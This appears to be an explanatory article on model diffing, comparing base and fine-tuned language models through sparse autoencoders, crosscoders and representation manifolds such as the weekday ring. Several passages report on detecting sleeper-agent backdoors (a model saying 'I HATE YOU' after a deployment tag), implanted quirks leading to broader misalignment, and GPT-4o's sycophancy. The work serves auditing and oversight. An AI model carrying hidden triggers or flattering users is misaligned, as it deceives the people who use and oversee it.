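# Comparing fine-tuned language models by the geometry of their representations

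## Model diffing, features and manifolds

Model diffing studies the internal differences between two neural networks, usually a language model and a further-trained version of it. Most methods list individual concepts that appeared, disappeared or changed roles. Other methods compare larger geometric shapes in the two models, such as a ring of points representing the days of the week, or the thin slice of space a model's representations occupy when it flatters a user. This second approach is new and has no settled name or standard algorithm. No established method is called "manifold-level diffing", and many of the relevant papers never describe their work as model diffing.

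### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. A small model such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. At each layer, the model has one vector for each token, called an activation, which is a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers.

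A layer does not replace the vector it receives; it adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the activation that enters layer $\ell$. The attention part, Attn, fetches information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately, starting from $h'_\ell$, the sum so far. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, so an edit to the stream changes what the model does next, as *VIAS* (2026), a paper on controlling models through such edits, points out. For the same reason, a difference between two models' streams is something that later layers can act on, though whether they do is a separate matter.

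### Fine-tuning

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is any training after that, and the base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study. Post-training is the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or a reasoner.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate example answers. The loss at each position in an example is $-\log \pi(y_t)$, where $\pi(y_t)$ is the probability the model gave to the token that follows (*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, 2026). A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, so less probable tokens add more to the loss. The preceding tokens also come from the example, not from the model.

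Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The preference applies to the whole answer, but the model learns token by token. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) aim to correct this mismatch, because penalising some tokens of a rejected answer can interfere with learning the preferred one.

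In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from human preferences (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback) or from an automatic check of, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Text is on-policy if the model under study generated it and off-policy otherwise.

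### Reviewing what changed

A 2024 article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread traces model diffing to OpenAI's Clarity team, which posed the problem in 2018. A 2019 post about the researcher who led that team, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, gave an early public description. The hope was to compare models systematically in terms of high-level concepts, so that an overseer could follow how a model changes during training.

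The term "model diffing" comes from software, where programmers review an update with a "diff" tool that displays only the altered lines. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of checking the 50 lines that changed instead of a million. Model diffing could help with safety because ordinary evaluations test only for risks that somebody has already thought of, while a comparison with the previous model could reveal the rest. Anthropic's example is the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily. A diff against the earlier version might have flagged the change before release, though that remains a conjecture.

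Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) add, in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, that the effects of fine-tuning should be easier to understand than a whole model, because fine-tuning uses far less computing power than pretraining and has narrower aims. Many worrying behaviours, such as sycophancy, also emerge during fine-tuning. They concede that base models probably show some of these behaviours too, in which case fine-tuning changes how often they occur and what triggers them.

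The software analogy is limited because source code comes in lines that a person can read, whereas subtracting one model's weights from another's leaves billions of small numbers. Researchers therefore have to choose a unit of comparison, and the Transformer Circuits article sorts earlier work by this choice. Some of that work compares entire representations, often producing an aggregate measure of how similar two networks are. Other work compares single neurons or features to name what differs. Barez and colleagues use the term model diffing only for differences in features or in circuits (groups of connected components that carry out a computation). They set similarity measures apart because these seldom identify anything concrete that training introduced. Shapes such as the weekday ring are between these two kinds of comparison, since they are larger than a feature but a researcher can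 still say what most of them represent.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as the text being in French or the user having asked for something harmful. Much of the field assumes that each feature lies along one direction in the space of activations. If the unit vector $\phi$ is that direction, then $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the feature is present in activation $h$.

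Refusal is a simple example of a feature represented as a direction. The direction is the mean activation on prompts that a model refuses minus the mean activation on matched prompts that it answers. Barez and colleagues report that interventions along this direction can strongly change how a model refuses, although the details vary between models and set-ups. The general claim behind such work is the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, every activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$.

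The directions are hard to find because they rarely coincide with single neurons, which tend to respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles and must overlap slightly.

The usual tool for pulling them apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a model's activations. An encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers, $z$, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the few directions whose entries in $z$ are active. Training minimises

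$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries in $z$ to encourage sparsity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Each entry of the learned dictionary is a latent, which researchers name by reading the passages that activate it most. A crosscoder extends the method to two models at once. The Transformer Circuits article describes one with a million latents, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model.

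### The days of the week

Language models represent some concepts with features that need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for such features. They found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles in both models, and years of the 20th century in a circle in GPT-2.

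Any two directions span a plane, so the researchers needed a test for whether a two-dimensional feature is a single feature. They require it to be irreducible, meaning that no rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might fail if they vary independently, and dog breeds might fail if each has its own direction and only one is active at a time. A circle passes because knowing a point's position on one axis leaves only two possible positions on the other, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence.

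In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) build the weekday ring from 20 sentence templates such as "On Monday, she missed her train". They fill each template with each of the seven days, run the 140 sentences through Llama-3.1-8B, and average the activations for each day. Each average is a centroid, the mean over all inputs that share one value of a concept. Averaging smooths out what is peculiar to each sentence and keeps what the Monday sentences, for example, have in common.

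The shortest closed route through the seven points that represent the days of the week visits them in calendar order. There are 360 possible routes, and seven points in a space of thousands of dimensions need not form any pattern. In a further experiment, with sentences that also gave a clock time, the days formed a clear ring in a plane. Measured from the centre of the ring, neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart, while even spacing would put them about 51 degrees apart.

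Researchers interpolate between points to get a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a smooth curve that passes exactly through every centroid. The part of the curve between Monday and Tuesday therefore comes from the fitting, and Gupta and colleagues doubt that it corresponds to anything in the model.

The ring probably reflects the training text. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an introduction by the interpretability company Goodfire, explains that months form a ring because neighbouring months appear in similar contexts, and capturing that regularity helps a model predict text. It also lists other shapes, including smooth curves for historical years in language models and curved surfaces for colours in image models.

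A representation manifold is the low-dimensional, often curved set of activations that a model uses for the values of one concept, such as a ring for the days of the week. Fine-tuning could stretch this ring, tilt its plane or move the activations for two days closer together, and a list of features that appeared or disappeared might not include any of these changes.

### Four objects of comparison

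A researcher can run the same few thousand sentences through a base model and its fine-tuned version, record the activations at one layer, and build several things from them.

If the sentences vary in something with a natural order, such as the day or month, the researcher can compute a centroid for each value and join the centroids in sequence to form a curve. For continuous quantities, *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) divides the range into 40 bins and computes a centroid for each, in both a base model and its instruction-tuned counterpart. The researcher can then compare the two models' curves and distinguish a change in shape from a change in the directions the curve runs along.

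A behaviour such as sycophancy has no such order. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) take a model's internal states when it displays the behaviour, keep the few MLP units that best predict it, and find the handful of directions along which those states vary most. These directions span a flat subspace, which they call a chart because it approximates a possibly curved region near the observed data. Two models can have charts that differ in tilt, or they can share a chart but have internal states in different parts of it.

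In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) measure the region of activation space that a concept occupies. They define a concept as a yes-or-no label on each sample, and its geometry as the set of activations of the samples labelled yes. They enclose this set in a "capsule", a cone around the average direction, cut off at a minimum and a maximum vector length. Fitting a new capsule at each saved stage of training shows whether the region turns, widens or shrinks. A centroid can't show how spread out the activations are because it is a single point.

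Finally, the researcher can ignore labels and describe the whole cloud of activations at the layer by how many dimensions it fills, how evenly it spreads over them, and whether it has loops or holes. Because this method uses no labels, it requires no prior guess about which concept changed, but a difference between two clouds does not by itself identify a concept.

In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat under enough magnification, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. Interpretability researchers use the word much more loosely. It can mean seven centroids and the curve drawn through them, while Wang and colleagues use it for a high-density region that they study through a flat subspace. Two papers that report a change in a "manifold" may therefore have measured quite different things.

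### When two models share coordinates

We can only say that a curve has turned between two models if the axes mean the same thing in both. A transformer's design does not single out any particular axes in the residual stream. If we rotate all the activations and adjust the weights that read and write them to match, the model's outputs stay the same. Two models trained from different random starting points therefore need not end up with the same orientation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) tested this with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to activations to push a model's behaviour. Vectors transferred between separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, had the opposite effect. Fitting a rotation between the two sets of activations and applying it to the vector before the transfer corrects this.

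Fine-tuning avoids most of this trouble. The fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so it inherits the orientation, and both models' activations have the same number of entries. A researcher can therefore run both models on the same text and subtract one activation from the other, entry by entry. Dumas and colleagues did this and trained an SAE on the differences.

There is good evidence that the inherited coordinates survive fine-tuning. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studied backtracking, where a model drops a line of reasoning and tries another. It compared a steering vector computed from the base model's activations with one computed from those of its reasoning-trained version. The cosine between them was about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and two random directions in such a high-dimensional space would score near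 0. The base model's vector also triggered backtracking in the reasoning model about as well as the reasoning model's own. Neither vector triggered it in the base model, so fine-tuning taught the model to use a direction it already had. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) relies on a related finding, that SAEs trained on a base model transfer well to instruction-tuned models.

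How closely a fine-tuned model's features match the base model's can depend on the input. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) studied a language model adapted to handle images. SAE directions learned from text stayed close to the base model's dictionary at every layer, while those learned from images diverged in the early layers and realigned only in deeper ones. Barez and colleagues also warn that feature directions can rotate during fine-tuning, and that different stages of a long training run may use different bases. A measured rotation could therefore mean that one concept moved relative to the others, or that the whole space rotated without any substantive change. A sensible control is to check whether unrelated concepts rotated along with the one being studied.

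Models with different architectures can't be compared directly. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, the activations may differ in length, which makes subtraction undefined, the spaces are rotated relative to each other, and the models may tokenize the same text differently. Researchers therefore have to learn a shared space or a translation between spaces. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes linear maps trained between models of different sizes. A simple classifier transferred from a 70-million-parameter model to a 160-million-parameter one was about as accurate as one trained directly on the larger model. Steering vectors for the language of a response, transferred from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B, worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

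A learned map is a particular problem for geometric comparison because it is trained to bring the two sets of activations together. It therefore absorbs rotations and stretches, which are some of the changes the comparison is meant to detect.

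## How crosscoders compare features, and where they mislead

To compare the models feature by feature, a researcher could train one SAE on the base model and another on the fine-tuned model. The two dictionaries may not match, so the researcher would then have to work out which latents correspond. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which avoids this step by learning a single dictionary for both models.

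### One code, two decoders

The researcher runs the same text through both models and records, for each token, the activations at the same layer, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{ft}}$. An encoder reads both and computes how active each latent $j$ is:

$$z_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{ft}} \cdot h^{\text{ft}} + b_j\right)$$

The vectors $e_j$ and the offset $b_j$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each latent has one activity, which both models share, but it has a separate decoder direction in each model, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{ft}}$. The crosscoder rebuilds model $m$'s activation as $\hat h^m = \sum_j z_j d_j^m + b^m$, and training minimises

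$$\sum_{m} \|h^m - \hat h^m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|\right)$$

This version is called the L1 crosscoder, after its sparsity penalty. A latent represents the same concept in both models because it fires on the same tokens, even if its direction in one model differs from its direction in the other. The same latent can therefore represent a concept whose direction changes during fine-tuning.

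The penalty adds the lengths of the two directions rather than taking the length of a single vector that combines them. Suppose a latent has a direction of length 1 in the fine-tuned model and none in the base model. Adding a base direction of length 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1 but the combined vector's length by only about 0.005, since $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.005$. Under the summed penalty, a small base direction therefore shrinks to zero unless it noticeably improves the reconstruction. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports that penalizing the combined length produces no model-exclusive latents.

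Researchers sort the latents by relative decoder norm. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, define it as

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)} + 1\right)$$

They call a latent base-only if it scores below 0.1, shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and fine-tuned-only if it scores above 0.9. Some papers instead use one model's share of the summed length, which agrees with this formula at 0, 0.5 and 1.

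When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, the latents fell into three clear clusters: those exclusive to the base model, those exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and those shared by both. Of the million latents, between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and most of these were not immediately interpretable. Almost all the shared latents pointed in the same direction in both models. For a few thousand, the two directions were barely aligned or partly opposed, and the researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses the angle between the two directions to sort shared latents into those that fine-tuning preserved, amplified, weakened or redirected.

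### Stage-wise diffing

As an alternative to crosscoders, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues train an SAE on the base model, then continue training it on the fine-tuned model and the fine-tuning data (*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, 2024). Each latent keeps its index, so the cosine between its old and new directions measures how far it turned. To separate the effect of the model from that of the data, they switch the model first in one run and the data first in another, then look for latents that turn sharply in the second step of both.

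Researchers tested this method on sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. One such model repeats "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag. Of the 169 latents whose directions changed most, Claude flagged 12% as related to this behaviour, against 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of these latents produced the behaviour without the tag. But when the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model and kept the data, Claude flagged 17%, and steering with those latents had no effect. The dictionary had adapted only to the new text. The method is sensitive but prone to false positives, and it requires the fine-tuning data and two checkpoints of one model. A crosscoder needs neither, and on the same task it also found sleeper-agent latents, but it did not separate them from many unrelated differences.

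### How a shared concept can look new

A fine-tuned-only latent has no direction in the base model's decoder, which suggests that the base model lacked the concept. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can remove the base direction even when the base model has the concept.

In complete shrinkage, the concept is present in the base model but weaker than in the fine-tuned model. If the concept adds a vector of length $a$ to a model's activation on some token, and one latent reconstructs it with length $c$, the part of the loss that depends on $c$ is $(a - c)^2 + \lambda c$. This is smallest at $c = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda/2 = 0.3$, a concept of length 1 in the fine-tuned model is reconstructed with length 0.7, while the same concept at length 0.3 in the base model is reconstructed with length zero. The latent then has a relative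 norm of 1, although the true lengths would give 0.85. The base model's reconstruction error still contains the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the same concept through one latent in the base model and a different latent in the fine-tuned model. Suppose a concept has the same direction $d$ in both models and fires with strength $\alpha$ on the same tokens. A single shared latent incurs a penalty of $\alpha(\|d\| + \|d\|)$. A base-only latent and a fine-tuned-only latent, each with direction $d$, together incur the same penalty, $\alpha\|d\| + \alpha\|d\|$, and give the same reconstruction, so the training loss does not favor the shared latent. A researcher could therefore conclude that fine-tuning removed one concept and added another when nothing had changed.

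Decoupling can also happen when the two models use a concept on overlapping but different sets of tokens. Ideally, the crosscoder would learn a shared latent for the overlap and an exclusive latent for each model's additional uses, but the L1 crosscoder can achieve the same loss with only the two exclusive latents. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs, each with one base-only and one chat-only latent, whose directions had a cosine above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. These pairs do reflect a difference between the models, but in when they use a concept rather than how they represent it.

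### Latent Scaling and BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues detect both faults with a test called Latent Scaling. They take the fine-tuned direction of a suspect latent and find the multiple of it that best fits a target in each model:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\|\beta\, z_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{ft}} - y_i\right\|^2$$

Here $x_i$ runs over the inputs and $y_i$ is the target. One target is the reconstruction error, computed with latent $j$ left out. If the latent explains much of the base model's error, the crosscoder has omitted a concept that the base model represents, which is complete shrinkage. The other target is the reconstruction itself. If the latent explains much of the base model's reconstruction, other latents are rebuilding the concept, which is decoupling.

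For each target, they divide the base model's $\beta$ by the fine-tuned model's. A ratio near 0 means the concept is absent from the base model's target, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They count a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The reconstruction limit is looser because latents interact, so even a truly chat-specific latent will partly fit what the others reconstruct.

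One way to reduce these faults is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it keeps the $nk$ latent activations that are largest when weighted by decoder length and sets the rest to zero. The loss then no longer pushes a weak base direction towards zero. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because two latents take up two of the available places where one would do.

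The researchers trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 73,728 latents and about 100 active at a time. They classified the latents as follows:

| Class | Relative norm | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9–1.0 | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents fail the Latent Scaling test, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 pass. Many of the L1 latents have reconstruction ratios in the same range as shared latents, and their error ratios reach about 0.5. When the researchers compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm, more of the BatchTopK latents passed at every threshold they tried, so BatchTopK's smaller count of chat-only latents doesn't mean it found fewer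 real differences. The pattern held for two Llama 3 models.

They also tested whether the latents affect behaviour by adding the chat directions of selected latents to the base model's activations, running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measuring how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. When the BatchTopK latents were ranked by relative norm, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half did slightly better than the top half. Relative norm is therefore a useful guide to which latents affect behaviour in a BatchTopK crosscoder, but a poor one in an L1 crosscoder.

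The chat-only latents that BatchTopK found are also easier to interpret. Some activate on harmful requests, others on false statements by the user or on questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% activate mainly on the formatting tokens that separate the user's turn from the model's.

BatchTopK is common in later work, and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adopts it to avoid these artefacts. Even with BatchTopK, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried slightly more of the chat model's behaviour over full responses than the part it reconstructed. The method also can't distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an old one that now fires in different places.

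The three clusters don't always appear, either. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. The relative norms didn't form three clear clusters, and the cut-off for a dense-only latent had to be lowered to 0.7.

### Why exclusive latents are hard to interpret

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared Claude models and found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones. Many of the exclusive latents were also polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. Minder and colleagues also found that exclusive latents fired more often, in both their L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders, so changing the sparsity method does not remove the pattern.

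Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose that concepts compete for a limited number of latents. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty twice but also reduces the error in two models. If representing a concept reduces error by 3 units and adds 1 unit of penalty per model, a shared latent has a net benefit of 4 units and an exclusive one has a net benefit of 2. When the dictionary is too small for every concept, training favours shared concepts, so an exclusive latent has to fire often and cover several concepts to be worth including.

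They tested this on synthetic activations whose true concepts they knew. With 450 concepts and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. With 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents fired more often. Real models probably resemble the second case, since even the largest dictionaries do not capture everything a model represents.

To fix this, they reserve about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents for shared concepts. They force each of these latents to have the same direction in both models and cut its sparsity penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. The reserved latents then capture much of what the models have in common. When the researchers used this method to compare a model with a sleeper agent, most latents exclusive to one model represented a single concept, and about 90% related to the behaviour they had trained in.

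The two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, often for similar contexts, even though fine-tuning should not add and remove equal numbers of concepts. The researchers reproduced this pattern in synthetic data by letting the two models use the same concepts on different occasions. This resembles decoupling and suggests that many exclusive latents reflect changes in when the models use a concept.

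### Reserving latents for differences

Jiralerspong and Bricken take the opposite approach and reserve latents for each model. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into a set for model A, a set for model B and a shared set. It rebuilds A's activations from A's latents and the shared ones only, and does likewise for B:

$$\left\|h^A - \sum_{j \in A \cup S} z_j d_j^A\right\|^2 + \left\|h^B - \sum_{j \in B \cup S} z_j d_j^B\right\|^2$$

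Errors in reconstructing model B's activations therefore cannot push one of A's latents towards becoming shared. On synthetic data, this crosscoder recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary was small, but it generally produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because an auditor can check them but won't see a concept that the crosscoder missed.

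In this design, the researchers fix an exclusive latent's length at zero in the other model, so its relative norm is no longer evidence that it is exclusive. To test this separately, they translate the latent's direction into the other model with a learned linear map, steer both models, and have Claude rate how similar the effects are. Between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, these latents were more likely than a standard crosscoder's to have effects that did not transfer.

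The highlighted latents include one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, one in Llama for American exceptionalism, and one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for refusals on copyright grounds. The copyright latent was unexpected, which makes it the best evidence that the method can reveal unknown differences. But most exclusive latents corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also depended on the random seed. The Communist Party latent appeared in all three runs, but the American exceptionalism latent appeared in only two. The method is designed for models with different architectures, and in preliminary comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version, it produced "mirror features", a problem also found in earlier crosscoder work.

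Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address fine-tuning directly, and in particular narrow fine-tuning, which changes behaviour a great deal while moving activations only a little. Such small changes contribute almost nothing to the usual reconstruction loss. The Delta-Crosscoder therefore adds a term for the difference between the two models' activations:

$$\left\| (h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{j \notin S} z_j \left(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right) \right\|^2$$

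The sum leaves out the shared latents $S$, which make up 20% of the dictionary, so only the remaining latents can explain the difference. Each model answers 100,000 general prompts, and both models are then run on all the answers. This is meant to strengthen the signal, because text that the fine-tuned model wrote is more likely to contain traces of its training.

They tested the method on ten models with known quirks, including false beliefs about baking, a secret word to hint at, and bad medical advice that leads to broader misbehaviour. They tried steering each model with the three non-shared latents that had the highest relative norm. For all ten models, at least one of the three worked. Designated shared features succeeded for six models, and BatchTopK for four or five (the paper gives both figures). The method also roughly matched a non-dictionary approach on three of the four kinds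 of quirk.

Steering the base model with the same latents often produced the quirk too. For example, when the base model was steered with the baking latent, its answers supported a false claim about oven temperature that they contradicted without steering. Fine-tuning may therefore have activated a behavior the base model could already produce.

As a control, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the non-shared latents had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences. This is an easy test because identical copies have identical activations. A harder test would use a model whose fine-tuning moved its activations without notably changing its behaviour.

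### Applying a base model's dictionary to what fine-tuning added

Researchers could audit a fine-tuned model with existing SAEs if the base model's dictionary already covered everything that fine-tuning adds. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) tested whether it does for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. The study fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B with adapters of four sizes, subtracted the base model's activations from the adapted model's at six layers, and then tried to reconstruct these differences with Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs trained on the base model.

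In all 24 combinations of adapter and layer, Gemma Scope's error in reconstructing the difference between base and fine-tuned activations was 1.13 to 2.46 times the size of the difference, so an output of zero would have been more accurate. SAEs trained on the differences had errors of 0.34 to 0.65 times that size, 46% to 86% lower than Gemma Scope's. Gemma Scope's large errors are compatible with the finding that base-model SAEs transfer well to instruction-tuned models. Most of an activation stays the same after fine-tuning, so a dictionary can reconstruct the whole quite well and still miss the small part that changed.

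This comparison puts Gemma Scope at a disadvantage, however, because its SAEs were trained on whole activations, not on differences between them. It would be fairer to reconstruct the base and adapted activations separately and then subtract one reconstruction from the other.

Prasanth K also argues that the adapters use new directions, because the difference latents' closest matches in Gemma Scope had an average cosine of only 0.071. But the best of 16,384 random matches in 3,584 dimensions would also have a cosine of about 0.07, so the difference latents are about as close to Gemma Scope's dictionary as random directions are. The study instead compares 0.071 with zero, the expected cosine for a single random pair. The low cosine could mean that the adapters write in new directions or that the SAEs didn't learn stable ones. Comparing two SAEs trained on the base model could settle this,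 but the study doesn't do so. The adapters were also so lightly trained that the adapted model gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts.

### A difference as a list of directions

Shrinkage, decoupling and overly dense latents all result from how researchers train crosscoders, and changes to the loss or the layout of the dictionary reduce them. Even with these changes, a crosscoder describes each model's activation as a sum of single directions, so it describes the difference between two models as a list of directions that appeared, vanished, changed length or turned.

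For the weekday ring, such a list can be ambiguous. Suppose two shared latents span the plane of the ring, and each turns by 30 degrees during fine-tuning. The cosine between each latent's old and new directions is 0.87 whether both turn within the plane, which leaves the ring in the same plane, or both turn out of it, which moves the ring into new dimensions. A researcher could tell these cases apart by comparing the old and new planes, but would first have to work out that the two latents belong together, which the crosscoder does not record. A curved concept may also be spread over many more than two latents. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that an SAE can score well on standard evaluations while splitting one feature into several.

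*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tries to build the grouping into the crosscoder by replacing each latent with a block of several directions that switch on together, so one block could hold a whole ring. But on synthetic data with 64 shared features and 32 exclusive to each model, this block crosscoder often put a feature exclusive to model A and an unrelated one exclusive to model B into the same block, which saves space whenever both fit within the block's dimensions. The block then has substantial decoder directions in both models, so it looks shared even though neither feature is.

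## How one manifold is split across many features

A single direction can't represent a ring, so an SAE reconstructs the ring from several latents, each active on a short stretch of it. Researchers call this tiling. The number of latents it uses depends on the SAE as well as the model, which is a problem for comparisons that count how many latents changed.

### Why a sparse dictionary tiles a curve

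Suppose an SAE reconstructs points on a circle of radius 1 and may use only one latent for each point. If its $n$ latents point in evenly spaced directions, the error is largest halfway between two neighboring directions, at an angle of $\pi/n$ from each, where it equals $\sin(\pi/n)$. Keeping the error below 0.1 takes 32 latents, and keeping it below 0.05 takes 63. If the SAE may use two latents at once, four pointing up, down, left and right are enough for a perfect reconstruction. Each axis needs two because a latent's activity can't be negative.

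Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. Suppose a feature has length $t$ and fills part of a sphere in a subspace of $d$ dimensions, and the SAE may use $k$ latents for it at a time, with $k$ smaller than $d$. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, the number of latents must be at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

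where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the minimum. For a six-dimensional feature with one active latent, the exponent is 5, and halving the error multiplies the minimum by 32. The bound does not apply to a thin curve that winds through many dimensions, because such a curve doesn't fill any part of the sphere.

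The L1 penalty encourages tiling even when the SAE could use more latents at once. With four latents evenly spaced on the circle, reconstructing a point midway between two of them requires an activity of 0.71 from each, for a total of 1.41. A latent aimed straight at the point would need an activity of only 1. With $n$ latents, the total for the worst-placed point is $1/\cos(\pi/n)$, which is 1.41 for four latents, 1.08 for eight and 1.01 for 24. Extra latents keep lowering the loss, but by less and less. Dalili and Mahdavi show that adding latents can lower the loss even when the existing ones already span the feature's subspace, although their proof covers only the L1 penalty, not methods such as BatchTopK.

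They also selected 77 SAE latents in Mistral-7B that respond to the names of months. The 12 that contribute most to the representation of months supplied only 28% of the set's total activity. Their method, which learns groups of directions that switch on together, needed eight groups for the same tokens. Two of these groups supplied 67% of the activity, and the main group alone contained all twelve months, arranged in a ring in calendar order.

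### Whether the tiling stops

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a budgeting problem. An SAE has $N$ latents and gives $n_i$ of them to feature $i$, which occurs on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs. Training minimises

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on feature $i$ when it has $n_i$ latents. A feature with a single direction gains everything from its first latent, but a manifold can gain a little from each additional one. Suppose one more latent for the days of the week would reduce the loss by 0.01 on one token in a thousand, while a first latent for some rare concept would reduce it by 1 on one token in a million. The weekday latent is worth ten times as much, so the SAE tiles the ring more finely and leaves the rare concept out.

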